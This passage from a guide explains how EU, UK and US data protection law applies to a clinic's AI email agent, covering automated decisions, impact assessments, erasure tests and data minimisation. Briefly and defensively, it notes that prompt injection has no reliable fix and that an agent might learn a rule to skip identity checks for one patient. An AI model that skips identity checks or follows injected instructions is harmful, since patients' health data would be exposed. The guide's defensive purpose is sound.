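The healthcare exception doesn't cover everything an agent might infer. The ICO warns that agents may infer special category data even when their task doesn't require it. Suppose a patient asks to avoid late afternoons for one month, and the agent saves the note "observes Ramadan". The clinic now holds data about the patient's religion, which it didn't need for rescheduling. According to the ICO, an organisation whose agent could make such inferences must either have a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition and make people aware of the possibility, or restrict the agent's ability to infer and use the data. Restriction is simpler for the clinic, because the agent can save the preferred hours without the reason.

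Explicit consent is another exception, but the ICO expects it to be difficult to rely on for agents unless people have a genuine choice. A patient who must accept the agent to see a doctor has no such choice. The clinic could offer one by keeping a telephone line with the same waiting times. It would also have to act when a patient withdraws consent, and the ICO points out that complicated data flows make it harder to remove the data. By then the patient's data may be in the agent's memory, two sets of logs and the model company's systems.

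### People who write to the mailbox, and people they write about

A patient cancelling an appointment may tell the clinic's agent that her mother has had a stroke. The mother probably doesn't know that the clinic has this information. The ICO calls this "invisible processing", and people can't exercise their rights over data they don't know about. The GDPR protects the mother as much as the patient. If the stroke matters to the patient's own care, a doctor can record it as family history under the healthcare exception. If it only explains the cancellation, the agent has no reason to save it.

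Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. The statement describes several weeks of talks with global technology companies. The regulator is concerned that an agent connected to someone's email or direct messages gains access to private data on an unprecedented scale. The people who write to that user are unlikely to know that the agent exists.

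Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but they have now clearly committed to the Data Protection Commission not to do so. The regulator considers such training incompatible with the GDPR and a serious intrusion on both users and non-users. It does allow companies to train on special category data, but only if they comply fully with the GDPR, and several have promised not to use such data. The talks continue, and the regulator says it will take further action where necessary.

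These are promises and a regulator's view of the law, which carry less force than a formal decision or a court judgment. The statement names no companies, so the clinic can't tell whether its model company is among them. It deals with training and leaves other uses of agents' data for later. It also mainly concerns accounts that individuals connect, while the clinic's mailbox belongs to an organisation. But patients' emails are private messages full of health data, so both of the regulator's objections would apply to a model company that trained on them.

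The clinic should therefore put a ban on training into its contract and confirm that the account settings match. The Data Protection Commission reminds people that they can opt out of model training, but the clinic can't rely on patients to do this. A patient whose email reaches the model company through the clinic has no account there and may never learn the company's name.

EU law on AI training may become looser. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that this position would open personal data to AI training and weaken data protection. White describes the same aim more neutrally, as streamlining AI training. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the present GDPR applies.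 A contractual ban on training would protect the clinic's patients whether or not the law changes.

### When an action becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The AEPD, following guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, looks for effects substantial enough to deserve attention. A decision may qualify if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or exclude or discriminate against people.

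Much of what an agent does stays below this threshold. AEPD's example is an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries that match their declared interests. Sorting the clinic's mail into billing, appointments and everything else also stays below it, as long as staff read all three folders promptly. If the agent files a message about chest pain under "everything else" and nobody opens that folder until Monday, the sorting has affected the patient's treatment.

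A refused refund is harder to classify. If the clinic charged twice, the patient has a legal claim to the money, and a refusal arguably affects that claim whatever the amount. But the patient still has the claim after a refusal, and €40 will not alter most patients' circumstances. The clinic can avoid having to settle the question by letting the agent pay the clear cases and pass the rest to staff.

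Refusing a treatment slot is a much clearer case, since the 2017 guidelines give access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The clinic can't solve this by letting the agent only grant slots, because giving one patient the last appointment this week means refusing the next patient who asks. Staff should set aside urgent slots and decide who gets them.

Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person has given explicit consent. The controller must let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome, unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards. Health data, like other special category data, may be used for a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law. The healthcare exception that lets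 the clinic hold the records therefore does not by itself allow its agent to refuse treatment based on them. AEPD also notes that the GDPR limits decisions about children, which matters whenever a parent writes on a child's behalf.

The clinic could avoid Article 22 by having a person decide, but a person who only clicks "approve" may not be enough. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to refuse a slot could be the decision if staff nearly always follow it. The clinic can test for this by counting how often staff overrule the agent, though if they never do so in several hundred cases, it could be because the agent is very good or because nobody is checking its recommendations.

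### The UK's different rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

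A UK clinic can thus let an agent refuse refunds without fitting one of the old exceptions. The clinic must tell patients about the decision and let them respond, reach a person and contest the result. The change makes little difference to decisions about treatment slots. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law firm's summary, explains that the ICO's draft still treats automated decisions involving special category data as generally prohibited. A refund decision could also be prohibited if the agent consults a diagnosis to check whether a charge was correct. Letting the agent see only amounts and dates would be safer.

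According to the draft, reviewers should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, so that their involvement is meaningful. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that work ends before any real decision arises. If the clinic's staff spend a minute on each of the agent's drafts, they may have time to check an address, but probably not to judge whether a patient can safely wait three weeks.

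The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) dates this draft to 31 March 2026. The previous version remains available until the final text is ready. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. A UK clinic should check for both before it finalises its review procedure.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also have changed the EU's Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to drop that change in March, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. An EU clinic should follow the existing article until the legislators agree on a text.

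Actions outside Article 22 can still do serious harm. For example, AEPD notes that an agent that emails information may breach confidentiality without making a decision about anyone. It recommends planning from the start which actions the organisation can reverse. The clinic can undo a change to an appointment but not the sending of a letter to the wrong email address.

### The legal duty to secure the data

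Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures that suit the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the possible harm to people. Examples include encryption, the ability to keep systems confidential, accurate, available and resilient, and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. Validating the security of an agent with access to 40,000 health records is therefore part of a legal duty.

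In December 2023, in a case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful intrusion does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, which would be very difficult for a clinic without records of its security tests.

Prompt injection makes the standard harder to apply, because no available measure reliably stops it. The clinic could argue that it can't be required to use a defence that doesn't exist. A regulator could answer that the weakness was publicly known, and that the clinic should have limited the agent's access or not connected it at all. The regulator's argument is stronger, because Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and the clinic controls what the agent can access.

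Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. An organisation that only uses the system has separate duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system works.

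This article does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Unlike the data protection proposals, this part of the package is already law. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities on eligibility for health care.
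- 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment.

An agent that reschedules appointments and refunds double charges probably belongs to neither group. It could fall into the first group if the clinic let it rank emergencies, or the second if it began to recommend treatment. The duties generally apply to systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

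The clinic gains little from the delay. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from narrow provisions on matters such as correcting bias, so Article 32 of the GDPR applies from the agent's first day. The AI Act already requires the clinic to support its staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's risk class. For high-risk systems, the provider and its suppliers will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The clinic would benefit from asking its model company for similar terms now, because without them it may be unable to find out what changed in an update.

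### How far the UK and Spanish regulators agree

The two regulators agree on most of the main points. Both hold the organisation responsible and require a clear purpose. Both expect badly controlled agents to process too much data or unintentionally process special category data. Neither calls for an impact assessment for every agent. Both trace many of the legal problems to how an organisation designs and configures its agent, so the clinic can remove some of them by changing the design.

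The AEPD assigns roles for each kind of service, while the ICO mostly identifies the difficulty of assigning them. Their documents also differ in status. In *Next steps*, the ICO describes its report as early-stage thinking and tells readers not to treat it as guidance or a statement of its expectations. A UK clinic therefore can't defend itself by showing that it followed the report, but the duties the report describes still bind it because they come from the UK GDPR.

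The AEPD's guide is a better indication of how a regulator would treat a Spanish clinic, though it does not assess any particular use of an agent. Regulators in other EU countries may interpret the GDPR differently, and the courts ultimately decide what it means.

### The United States

In the US, the clinic would face different rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). This federal law covers most health care providers and health insurers, along with the contractors that handle patient data for them. The model company would be such a contractor, or "business associate", and would have to sign a contract before receiving any records. An insurer would have its own duties, much as in AEPD's analysis. The clinic could use records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking each patient, but outside treatment it would generally have to limit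 the data to the minimum necessary.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a US clinic to analyse the risks to its electronic records and protect against them, so the clinic also needs to examine what its agent can access. HIPAA has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. A patient who received a wrong refusal written by an agent would have to use other laws to challenge it.

California comes closer to the European approach. Under regulations adopted in 2025, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions to provide or deny health care, must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and in many cases let people opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, so a system can fall outside them if a human reviewer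 has real authority over the decision. Businesses must also carry out risk assessments for certain activities, such as processing sensitive personal information.

For many clinics, these rules apply to only part of their data. California's privacy law covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, and it exempts medical information protected by HIPAA or the state's medical privacy law. A large private clinic might therefore have to follow the California rules for data about job applicants and website visitors, but not for the patient records its agent opens.

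## Checking compliance with data-protection duties

The GDPR requires the clinic to comply and to be able to demonstrate it. A written policy shows only what the clinic intended, so the clinic also needs checks that the agent can fail. The EDPS (2025), which supervises EU institutions, expects them to demonstrate how they identified and reduced the risks of their AI systems. Where processing could seriously affect people, the AEPD asks for more than formal paperwork, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported.

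For the clinic, the main checks might look like this:

| Duty | Check | Evidence kept | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of processing (Article 30) | Compare the record with the agent's actual tools and data stores | Dated copies of both, with the differences | The record still describes a receptionist and omits the model company |
| Notices (Articles 13 and 14) | Compare the notice with the services the agent contacts | The notice, and screenshots of where patients see it | The notice omits a recipient |
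| Retention (Article 5) | Find the oldest item in every store | The query and its result | Nobody set a deletion date for the logs |
| Individual rights (Articles 15 to 22) | Request access and then erasure for an invented patient | Requests, replies and search results | Staff search only the patient records |
| Processor contracts (Article 28) | Match each processor to a contract, and the contract to the account settings | Contracts and screenshots of settings | The contract bans training, but the setting allows it |
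| International transfers (Articles 44 to 49) | Compare outgoing connections with the transfers on paper | Traffic log and transfer documents | The agent uses a translation service abroad that nobody listed |

The clinic should fix the passing result, such as "no prompt log older than 30 days", before it runs a check.

### The record of processing

An organisation's record of processing lists its purposes for using personal data, the types of data, recipients, transfers abroad, retention periods and security measures. The AEPD expects the controller to update this record when an agent replaces older means of processing, since any entry may have changed. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) that projects an organisation regards as minor improvements can need this review too.

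The clinic's old entry for appointments might list names and times but no outside recipients. With the agent, the clinic has to add the symptoms patients mention in emails, the model and logging companies as recipients, and a retention period for the agent's memory.

Kadlecová points out in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively* that duties under the GDPR depend more on the purpose, context and risk of a use than on the tool. The article recommends grouping similar uses and linking them to existing records. The clinic should therefore extend its entries for appointments and for billing, which involve different data and retention periods, instead of creating a single entry called "AI agent". The GDPR sets only a minimum for the record, so the clinic can add the agent's tools and credentials to give testers one list to check against.

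### When an impact assessment is necessary

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of how processing could harm people and how the controller will reduce that harm. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. AEPD regards agents as a new technology, but it does not think that every use of an agent requires an assessment, so the same agent may need one for some jobs but not others.

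The clinic's agent needs a data protection impact assessment because Article 35 of the GDPR specifically mentions large-scale processing of health data, and the clinic has 40,000 patients. An agent that books meeting rooms would rarely need one. The AEPD expects a new round of risk management whenever an agent is added to the processing, even if the controller can skip the assessment.

If the clinic's booking system already has an assessment, AEPD expects the clinic to review it when adding the agent. Article 35 also requires a review when the risk changes. Connecting a new data store, switching to another model provider or ending staff approval of refunds would be reasons to reopen the assessment, but correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions would not.

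Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* explains that controllers can choose their own DPIA format if it covers what Article 35 requires. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft common template in April 2026 (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). It took comments until 9 June and encourages organisations to use the draft in the meantime (EDPB, 2026). Once the template is final, national authorities will either adopt it or make their own templates compatible. The Digital Omnibus proposal could make a common template mandatory, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, so the clinic would do well to start with this one.

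### What the assessment contains

The assessment starts with a description of the processing, for which the clinic can use its map of data flows.

The clinic then has to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the web form takes over routine appointment changes, only the remaining 400 messages a day can justify an agent that reads email. The clinic should ask whether staff could answer those at an acceptable cost, and whether the agent needs the whole patient record to help them.

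The next part covers risks to people, including unintended side effects. If AEPD's customer service agent keeps its past cases in one undivided memory, customers could infer personal details about each other by asking carefully worded questions. At the clinic, a complaint about a bill might reveal a patient's treatment this way.

Rating many risks as low does not protect an organisation from a fine. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35. The clinic should give a reason for each rating and, where it can, a test result.

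The next step is to assess the safeguards and the risk that remains once they are in place. The clinic estimated earlier that one successful impersonator a month would expose 12 people a year. Suppose the software now sends replies only to the address on the patient's record, and tests confirm that it does. If one impersonator in six can also open the patient's mailbox, two people a year are still exposed. Those two may be in the most danger, because a violent former partner is more likely than a stranger to know the password. So the clinic can't call the remaining risk low just because fewer people are exposed. It could leave appointment times out of emails and have patients log in with a code sent to their phone to see them.

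Having staff check every reply is a weaker safeguard. A supervisor with a minute per email will miss some of the failures that stem from poor design, and the AEPD warns against blaming the supervisor for such failures.

The clinic must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of patients where appropriate. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the clinic to consult the regulator before processing begins. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can add six more for complex cases, so the clinic should allow 14 weeks before launch. The regulator can also prohibit the processing.

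Regulators sometimes review a supplier's assessment too. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the Irish regulator reviewed OpenAI's assessment for ChatGPT Agent before its EU launch in July 2025. Such a document can help the clinic describe the model, but OpenAI could not have assessed the effects on this clinic's patients.

The AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission has published a draft questionnaire for it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The clinic probably doesn't need this assessment unless its agent starts to rank emergencies. If it does, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines it with the data protection impact assessment in one document.

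### A test of access and erasure

Suppose a patient asks a clinic for a copy of her data and, after reading it, asks the clinic to erase all of it. The clinic has one month to respond to each request, or up to three months if the request is complex.

Many organisations mishandle such requests even without an agent. MLex's *Failure to meet GDPR basics in Ireland is widespread, DPC report says* (2026) lists this among the recurring failures in the Irish regulator's annual report. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lessons to learn* reports that access requests made up 34% of the complaints the regulator received, and that late replies and unexplained redactions are common problems. To explain redactions, Ryan's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026) recommends listing the documents withheld, with the reason and the legal provision for each. Erasure is also under closer scrutiny, with coordinated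 enforcement across the EU, according to Forvis Mazars' *Ireland data protection newsletter* (2026).

An agent adds copies in places that staff don't normally search. AEPD holds that using an agent should not reduce people's rights, and that its memory and logs must be designed to support them. Osborne Clarke notes that requests can cover the prompts themselves and other intermediate material. For one patient, the copies might be here:

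| Store | What it may contain | How a tester looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | Her record and an uploaded letter | Search by patient number and by name |
| Agent's memory | "Prefers early appointments" | Export every entry and search the export |
| Search index | Passages from her letter, stored as numbers so that the agent can search by meaning | Search by document number and by meaning |
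| Summaries | A paraphrase of her complaint in a weekly report | Read the reports from the weeks in question |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls and results | Search the clinic's copy and the logging company's |
| Backups | All of the above, as of each night | Restore one on an isolated machine |
| Model company's store | Prompts and answers | Ask the company, quoting the identifier of each call |

The tester should use an invented patient, whose data nobody can harm or lawfully need. Before release, the test runs on a copy of the system with the same deletion routines, backups and contract settings. It goes as follows:

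1. Create a patient with a name that appears nowhere else. Plant a different marker through each route, such as one odd phrase in an email, another in an uploaded letter and a third in a payment note. If a copy survives, its marker shows how it got in.
2. Include a fact that the agent will probably paraphrase. If the email mentions an allergy to quince, a summary may say "fruit allergy", which an exact search would miss.
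3. Have the agent answer the email, refund a payment and move an appointment.
4. Search every store before deleting anything. If a search can't find a copy that the tester knows is there, finding nothing after deletion would be meaningless.
5. Request access as the patient, and compare the reply with the search results. Send the same request from an unknown address too. The clinic fails if it sends her data there.
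6. Request erasure. Staff write down what they delete, what they keep and why.
7. Repeat every search, first at once and then when each retention period ends.
8. Restore a backup from before the deletion, and check that the clinic's deletion list removes her again before anyone uses the restored system.
9. Question the agent last, because each question creates new prompts and logs.

The tester should ask both direct and indirect questions. AEPD describes "model leakage", in which harmless-looking answers together reveal something confidential. The tester might ask by name for everything about the patient, then ask in a new session which patients prefer early appointments or avoid certain fruit. Since answers vary, each question is worth asking about 20 times.

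If the agent mentions the quince, the clinic has found a clear failure and can look for its source. If the agent says it has never heard of her, the clinic has learned much less, because the agent may have refused to answer or searched badly. The main evidence therefore comes from searching the data stores directly.

Suppose the letter has been deleted from the record system, but the search index still returns a passage from it. The deletion routine evidently does not cover the index. The clinic can store the document number with each indexed passage, delete the passages along with the document, and run the test again.

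### What the clinic may keep

The right to erasure has exceptions, including data that the controller must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Germany requires doctors to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. Spain's national minimum is five years from discharge, and some regions require longer. A clinic may therefore refuse part of a real patient's request for complete erasure. It must tell her why and that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. Tax law will usually also require the clinic to keep the refund entry for some years.

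These exceptions cover the medical record and the accounts, but not every copy the agent made of them. After a request like hers, the record system should still hold the medical record, but the agent should not be able to access it, and the memory and search index should contain nothing about her. A test on the invented patient should include this case by marking part of her file as subject to a retention law.

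Logs are more difficult, because the clinic may need them to investigate an intrusion. A short, fixed retention period is easier to justify than an indefinite one. When that period ends, the clinic could delete the text and keep only the time, the tool and a code for the patient, though the code is still personal data if staff can link it to her.

The GDPR has no express exception for backups. Removing one person's data from a compressed backup may be impractical, and the ICO accepts that the data can stay there until the organisation overwrites them, as long as it puts them "beyond use" and tells the person clearly what will happen. Restoring a backup, as in the test, shows whether the clinic can do what it told the person it would.

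The clinic can't search the model company's store, so it relies on the contract and the company's written confirmation. Even an honest company may be unable to delete data on request. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The order did not affect business customers whose agreements kept OpenAI from storing their prompts. The clinic should ask for such an agreement, because deletion is then much less of a problem.

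Retention also needs checking when nobody has made a request. Finding the oldest item in each store takes a few minutes and shows whether automatic deletion works. The actual retention periods must also match those in the privacy notice. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* describes how the Irish regulator got Etsy, an online marketplace, to state its chatbot's retention periods in its privacy policy.

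### Notices and what the Irish regulator found

A notice sets out who uses people's data, why, for how long and who the organisation shares it with. AEPD expects the notice to identify any new recipients that an agent brings in, changed storage periods and additional automated decisions.

In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The regulator had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that transparency was a problem in 72% of decisions. "Decisions" may be too strong a word, since this supervision is voluntary and separate from the regulator's formal inquiries.

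The 72% figure comes from companies that discussed their plans with the regulator, many of them very large, so it is not a failure rate for AI products in general. A clinic may do better or worse, but the figure is still a good reason to check notices early. The regulator criticised notices that are hard to find, not directed at users, or placed in features people don't use. It also insisted that informing people after processing cannot make up for failing to inform them beforehand.

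The clinic could give notice too late. A notice on a web page won't reach a patient who already has the email address and never visits the site. The clinic could put the notice in appointment letters and have the mail server send new correspondents a short version before the agent opens their message. To test this, someone with no connection to the clinic sends an email, and the tester compares the time of the notice with the time of the first prompt.

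People whom patients mention are harder to inform. The GDPR does not require the clinic to notify a patient's mother about the data it holds on her if professional secrecy obliges it to keep that data confidential.

### Comparing notices and transfers with network traffic

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a legal safeguard, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or a contract with standard clauses. If an agent causes transfers without such a safeguard, AEPD tells the controller to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another type.

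The clinic can't check this from paperwork alone, because the agent may call services that nobody wrote down. In a traffic test, the clinic routes all the agent's outgoing connections through a proxy, a server that passes them on and logs each destination. It then sends the agent a few hundred invented emails designed to make it use every tool. Some are in Polish, have damaged attachments or ask questions the agent can't answer from its own records, because unusual emails like these may lead it to call outside services.

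Suppose the log shows 11 destinations and the record of processing lists eight. One of the three unlisted destinations might deliver software updates and receive no personal data. The second might be an error-reporting service that receives part of each failed prompt, and the third might be a translation website. The clinic would block the website and either switch off the error reports or put a contract and a transfer safeguard in place. It would then correct the record and the notice.

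Encryption hides what the agent sends, so the clinic may have to set up the proxy to decrypt test traffic. A server's location is also weak evidence of who can read the data, because an engineer in another country may have remote access. The Irish regulator's 2025 decision against TikTok concerned such access from China to European users' data. Mondaq's *Data Protection Enforcement in Ireland* explains that the regulator found TikTok's privacy policy inadequate because it did not name the countries involved outside the European Economic Area.

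The test also can't detect calls that start on the model company's own servers. If the model runs a web search there, the clinic sees only its own connection to the company. For these transfers, the clinic has to rely on the company's list of sub-processors, its contract with the company and any right to audit. The clinic therefore still needs the transfer documents, although a clean traffic log supports them.

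### Using language models to check compliance

Checking contracts, notices and logs by hand takes time, and researchers have tried to automate it. *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (Amaral, Azeem and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that compares processor contracts with requirements drawn from the GDPR. The system breaks each sentence of a contract into parts, such as who must act and what they must do, and looks for a match with each requirement.

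On 30 real contracts, the system found 618 of 750 violations, missing more than four per contract on average, and raised 76 false alarms. It predates today's language models, which probably make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect reading of a contract would not show whether the company follows it.

AudAgent (Zheng and Hu, 2025) monitors the agent itself. Several language models translate a privacy policy into formal rules and vote on the result. A detector labels personal data as the agent handles them, and ordinary software compares each use with the rules. This division is sensible because a fixed rule produces the same result every time, and the clinic can read the rules before relying on them.

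Mistakes can enter at both earlier stages. A detector that is good at finding names and card numbers may miss a phrase like "the usual scan, after what happened in May", which could reveal a pregnancy loss to anyone who knows the patient. If a policy allows any use that "improves our services", the rules will allow almost anything. Even a perfect result would show only that the agent follows the policy, which may be unlawful.

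Before relying on such a tool, the clinic should have staff label a few hundred of the agent's test exchanges and count the violations the tool misses. Suppose 20 of 500 exchanges contain a violation, and the tool catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 24 other exchanges. Staff would then read 42 exchanges instead of 500, but would miss two violations. The clinic could use the tool every day and still have a person read a random sample of the exchanges it didn't flag.

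AEPD also suggests using an agent to monitor the terms of many suppliers and check whether the suppliers keep to them. This suits a language model well, since suppliers change their terms often and a person can dismiss a false alarm after a few minutes of reading. But the terms are untrusted content, so this agent should have no access to patient data.

### What ISO certificates establish

The model company may offer certificates to the clinic as evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and carrying out internal audits. ISO/IEC 27701 does the same for privacy. Since its 2025 edition, organisations can follow it without also adopting ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security.

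A certificate from an accredited body shows that outside auditors examined a sample of the company's procedures and found they met the standard. This helps the clinic choose between suppliers, because a company with no process for handling deletion requests will probably handle them badly. But the auditors certify the management system, not a particular agent, so they don't establish that the agent resists prompt injection, that the clinic has a legal basis for processing patient data, or that a particular patient's data have been deleted from a search index.

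The clinic should also read the certificate's scope, which may cover the company's consulting business but exclude the service that receives the clinic's prompts. The statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company applies and those it excludes, is often more informative than the certificate.

Neither ISO certificate is a GDPR certification. Article 42 of the GDPR provides for separate schemes with criteria that data protection authorities approve, and even certification under those schemes does not reduce the controller's responsibility. If the model company has both ISO certificates but can't confirm that it deleted the invented patient's prompts, the clinic should record the erasure test as failed.

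## Limiting the personal data the agent sees, remembers and shares

The erasure test has to cover seven kinds of store because the agent copies patients' data into each of them. The clinic can avoid many of these copies by giving the agent less data. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires the clinic to use only the personal data that a stated purpose needs.

The software around the model should set most of the limits on what personal data the agent can use. If the clinic only instructs the agent to use no more than it needs, the model determines how much that is. *GapLeak* (2026) points out that such rules narrow what an agent is authorised to use, but the agent can still access more sensitive sources.

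### From the query to the outside service

If a patient reports a double charge in March, a general database tool lets the model write any query, including one that returns her whole record. A narrower tool lists only one patient's payments for one month. The model supplies the month, and the software looks up the patient number from the sender's address. If the address is unknown or shared by two family members, the tool returns nothing and staff take over.

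Suppose a record has 30 fields and a billing question needs four of them: the visit date, the charge date, the amount and the payment reference. The agent's reach is then:

| Access | Records | Fields within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The whole database | 40,000 | 1,200,000 |
| The sender's record | 1 | 30 |
| The billing fields of the sender's record | 1 | 4 |

These proportions resemble those in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a set of tests in which the typical scenario holds 29 sensitive fields and the task needs three. The three designs may look alike on an ordinary day, because the agent opens one record per email, but they differ when a query goes wrong. Counting fields also understates the benefit of leaving out free text, since one field of doctor's notes can reveal more than the other 29 together.

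Even a query can disclose sensitive information through the table and column names it contains. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, notes that these names are sensitive too. If a clinic's agent sends the model company a list of columns that includes "HIV result", the company learns that the clinic records people's HIV results. Tool descriptions should therefore use neutral names for tables and columns.

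An agent often needs only a yes-or-no answer. To move an appointment, it can ask whether Tuesday at ten is free instead of reading the whole appointment book, which includes other patients' names. However, a developer has to foresee every question the agent will need to ask. For example, an agent that can only ask whether two charges match will not find out that the second was for a blood test. Yes-or-no answers can also be sensitive themselves ("is she a patient here?"), and enough of them reveal the whole patient list, so the software should cap the number of questions the agent can ask per email.

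Before a prompt goes to the model company, the software can replace the patient's name, address and number with a code such as "Patient K7", then put the real details back into the reply. This is pseudonymisation, and the coded text is still personal data because the clinic can link it back to the patient. Using a new code for each conversation makes it harder for the model company to connect one patient's emails over the years. The technique works well for fixed fields but less well for free text, where a patient can identify herself without typing a surname, for example by signing as "Ana from the bakery opposite".

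Tool results pass through software before they reach the model, so the clinic can use that software to remove whatever the task doesn't need. A list of permitted fields is safer than a search for forbidden patterns. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several detectors on 1,000 excerpts from agents' activity, matching known markers and formats found only 18% of the leaks, because agents mostly paraphrase what they disclose. A field list can't filter the contents of an uploaded letter, so the simplest rule is to keep letters out of billing tasks.

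The agent should also limit what it sends to outside services. The card company needs only an amount and a payment reference. The description on a refund should be "refund" and not name the treatment, because the patient's husband may read the bank statement. A calendar invitation should give the time and place but leave the description field empty, since anyone who shares the patient's calendar can read it.

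### What the agent remembers

Developers usually divide an agent's memory into four types, which differ in how much personal data they collect and how long they keep it.

| Type | What it holds | Example at the clinic | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The text in the current prompt | Today's email and the March payments | Clear it after each email |
| Semantic | Facts | "Patient K7 prefers mornings" | Permit a short list of facts, without reasons |
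| Episodic | Past events | "On 3 March she complained about a double charge and received €40" | Delete after a fixed period |
| Procedural | Ways of doing a task | "Check both payment systems before replying" | Allow no personal data, and have staff approve changes |

Episodic memory collects the most personal data, because a useful record of an event includes who did what and why. Procedural memory should contain none, but an agent that learns from experience may derive a procedure from its dealings with one person. For example, it might store the rule "When Mrs Ortega writes, skip the identity check", which contains personal data and creates a security hole.

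The simplest design puts all of this in one store, which the agent searches for anything that resembles the current email, so one patient's question can bring up another's complaint. AEPD lists dividing the memory, strict retention periods and switching storage off among its recommended measures. The clinic can divide the memory in three ways:

- By purpose. Billing tasks can't read what the agent saved while arranging appointments, so a symptom that explained a cancellation doesn't turn up in a letter about a refund.
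- By case. Each email thread has its own store, which the software deletes when the matter closes. An error or a planted instruction in one thread doesn't reach the next.
- By user. Each patient has a separate store, and the software opens it by patient number. The agent can't mention one patient's data to another by confusing their memories.

Each way of dividing memory makes the agent less useful. If memory is divided by case, a patient has to repeat in June what she explained in March. If it is divided by purpose and the patient moves her appointment, the agent can't see the change when it handles billing, and may charge her for missing it. If every patient's memory is separate, the agent can't detect that 30 people reported a double charge on the same night. Staff can fix the last problem by recording the general fact, without names, in a small shared store.

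El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that blocked unneeded fields in memory entries and in messages between agents, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Leaks in those places fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks needed the agents to share data. If the clinic lost the same 4.7 points on the 400 emails a day that remain after the web form, staff would have to finish about 19 more emails a day. That seems acceptable for the reduction in leaks, although the experiment was small and the true loss could be anywhere between one and eight points.

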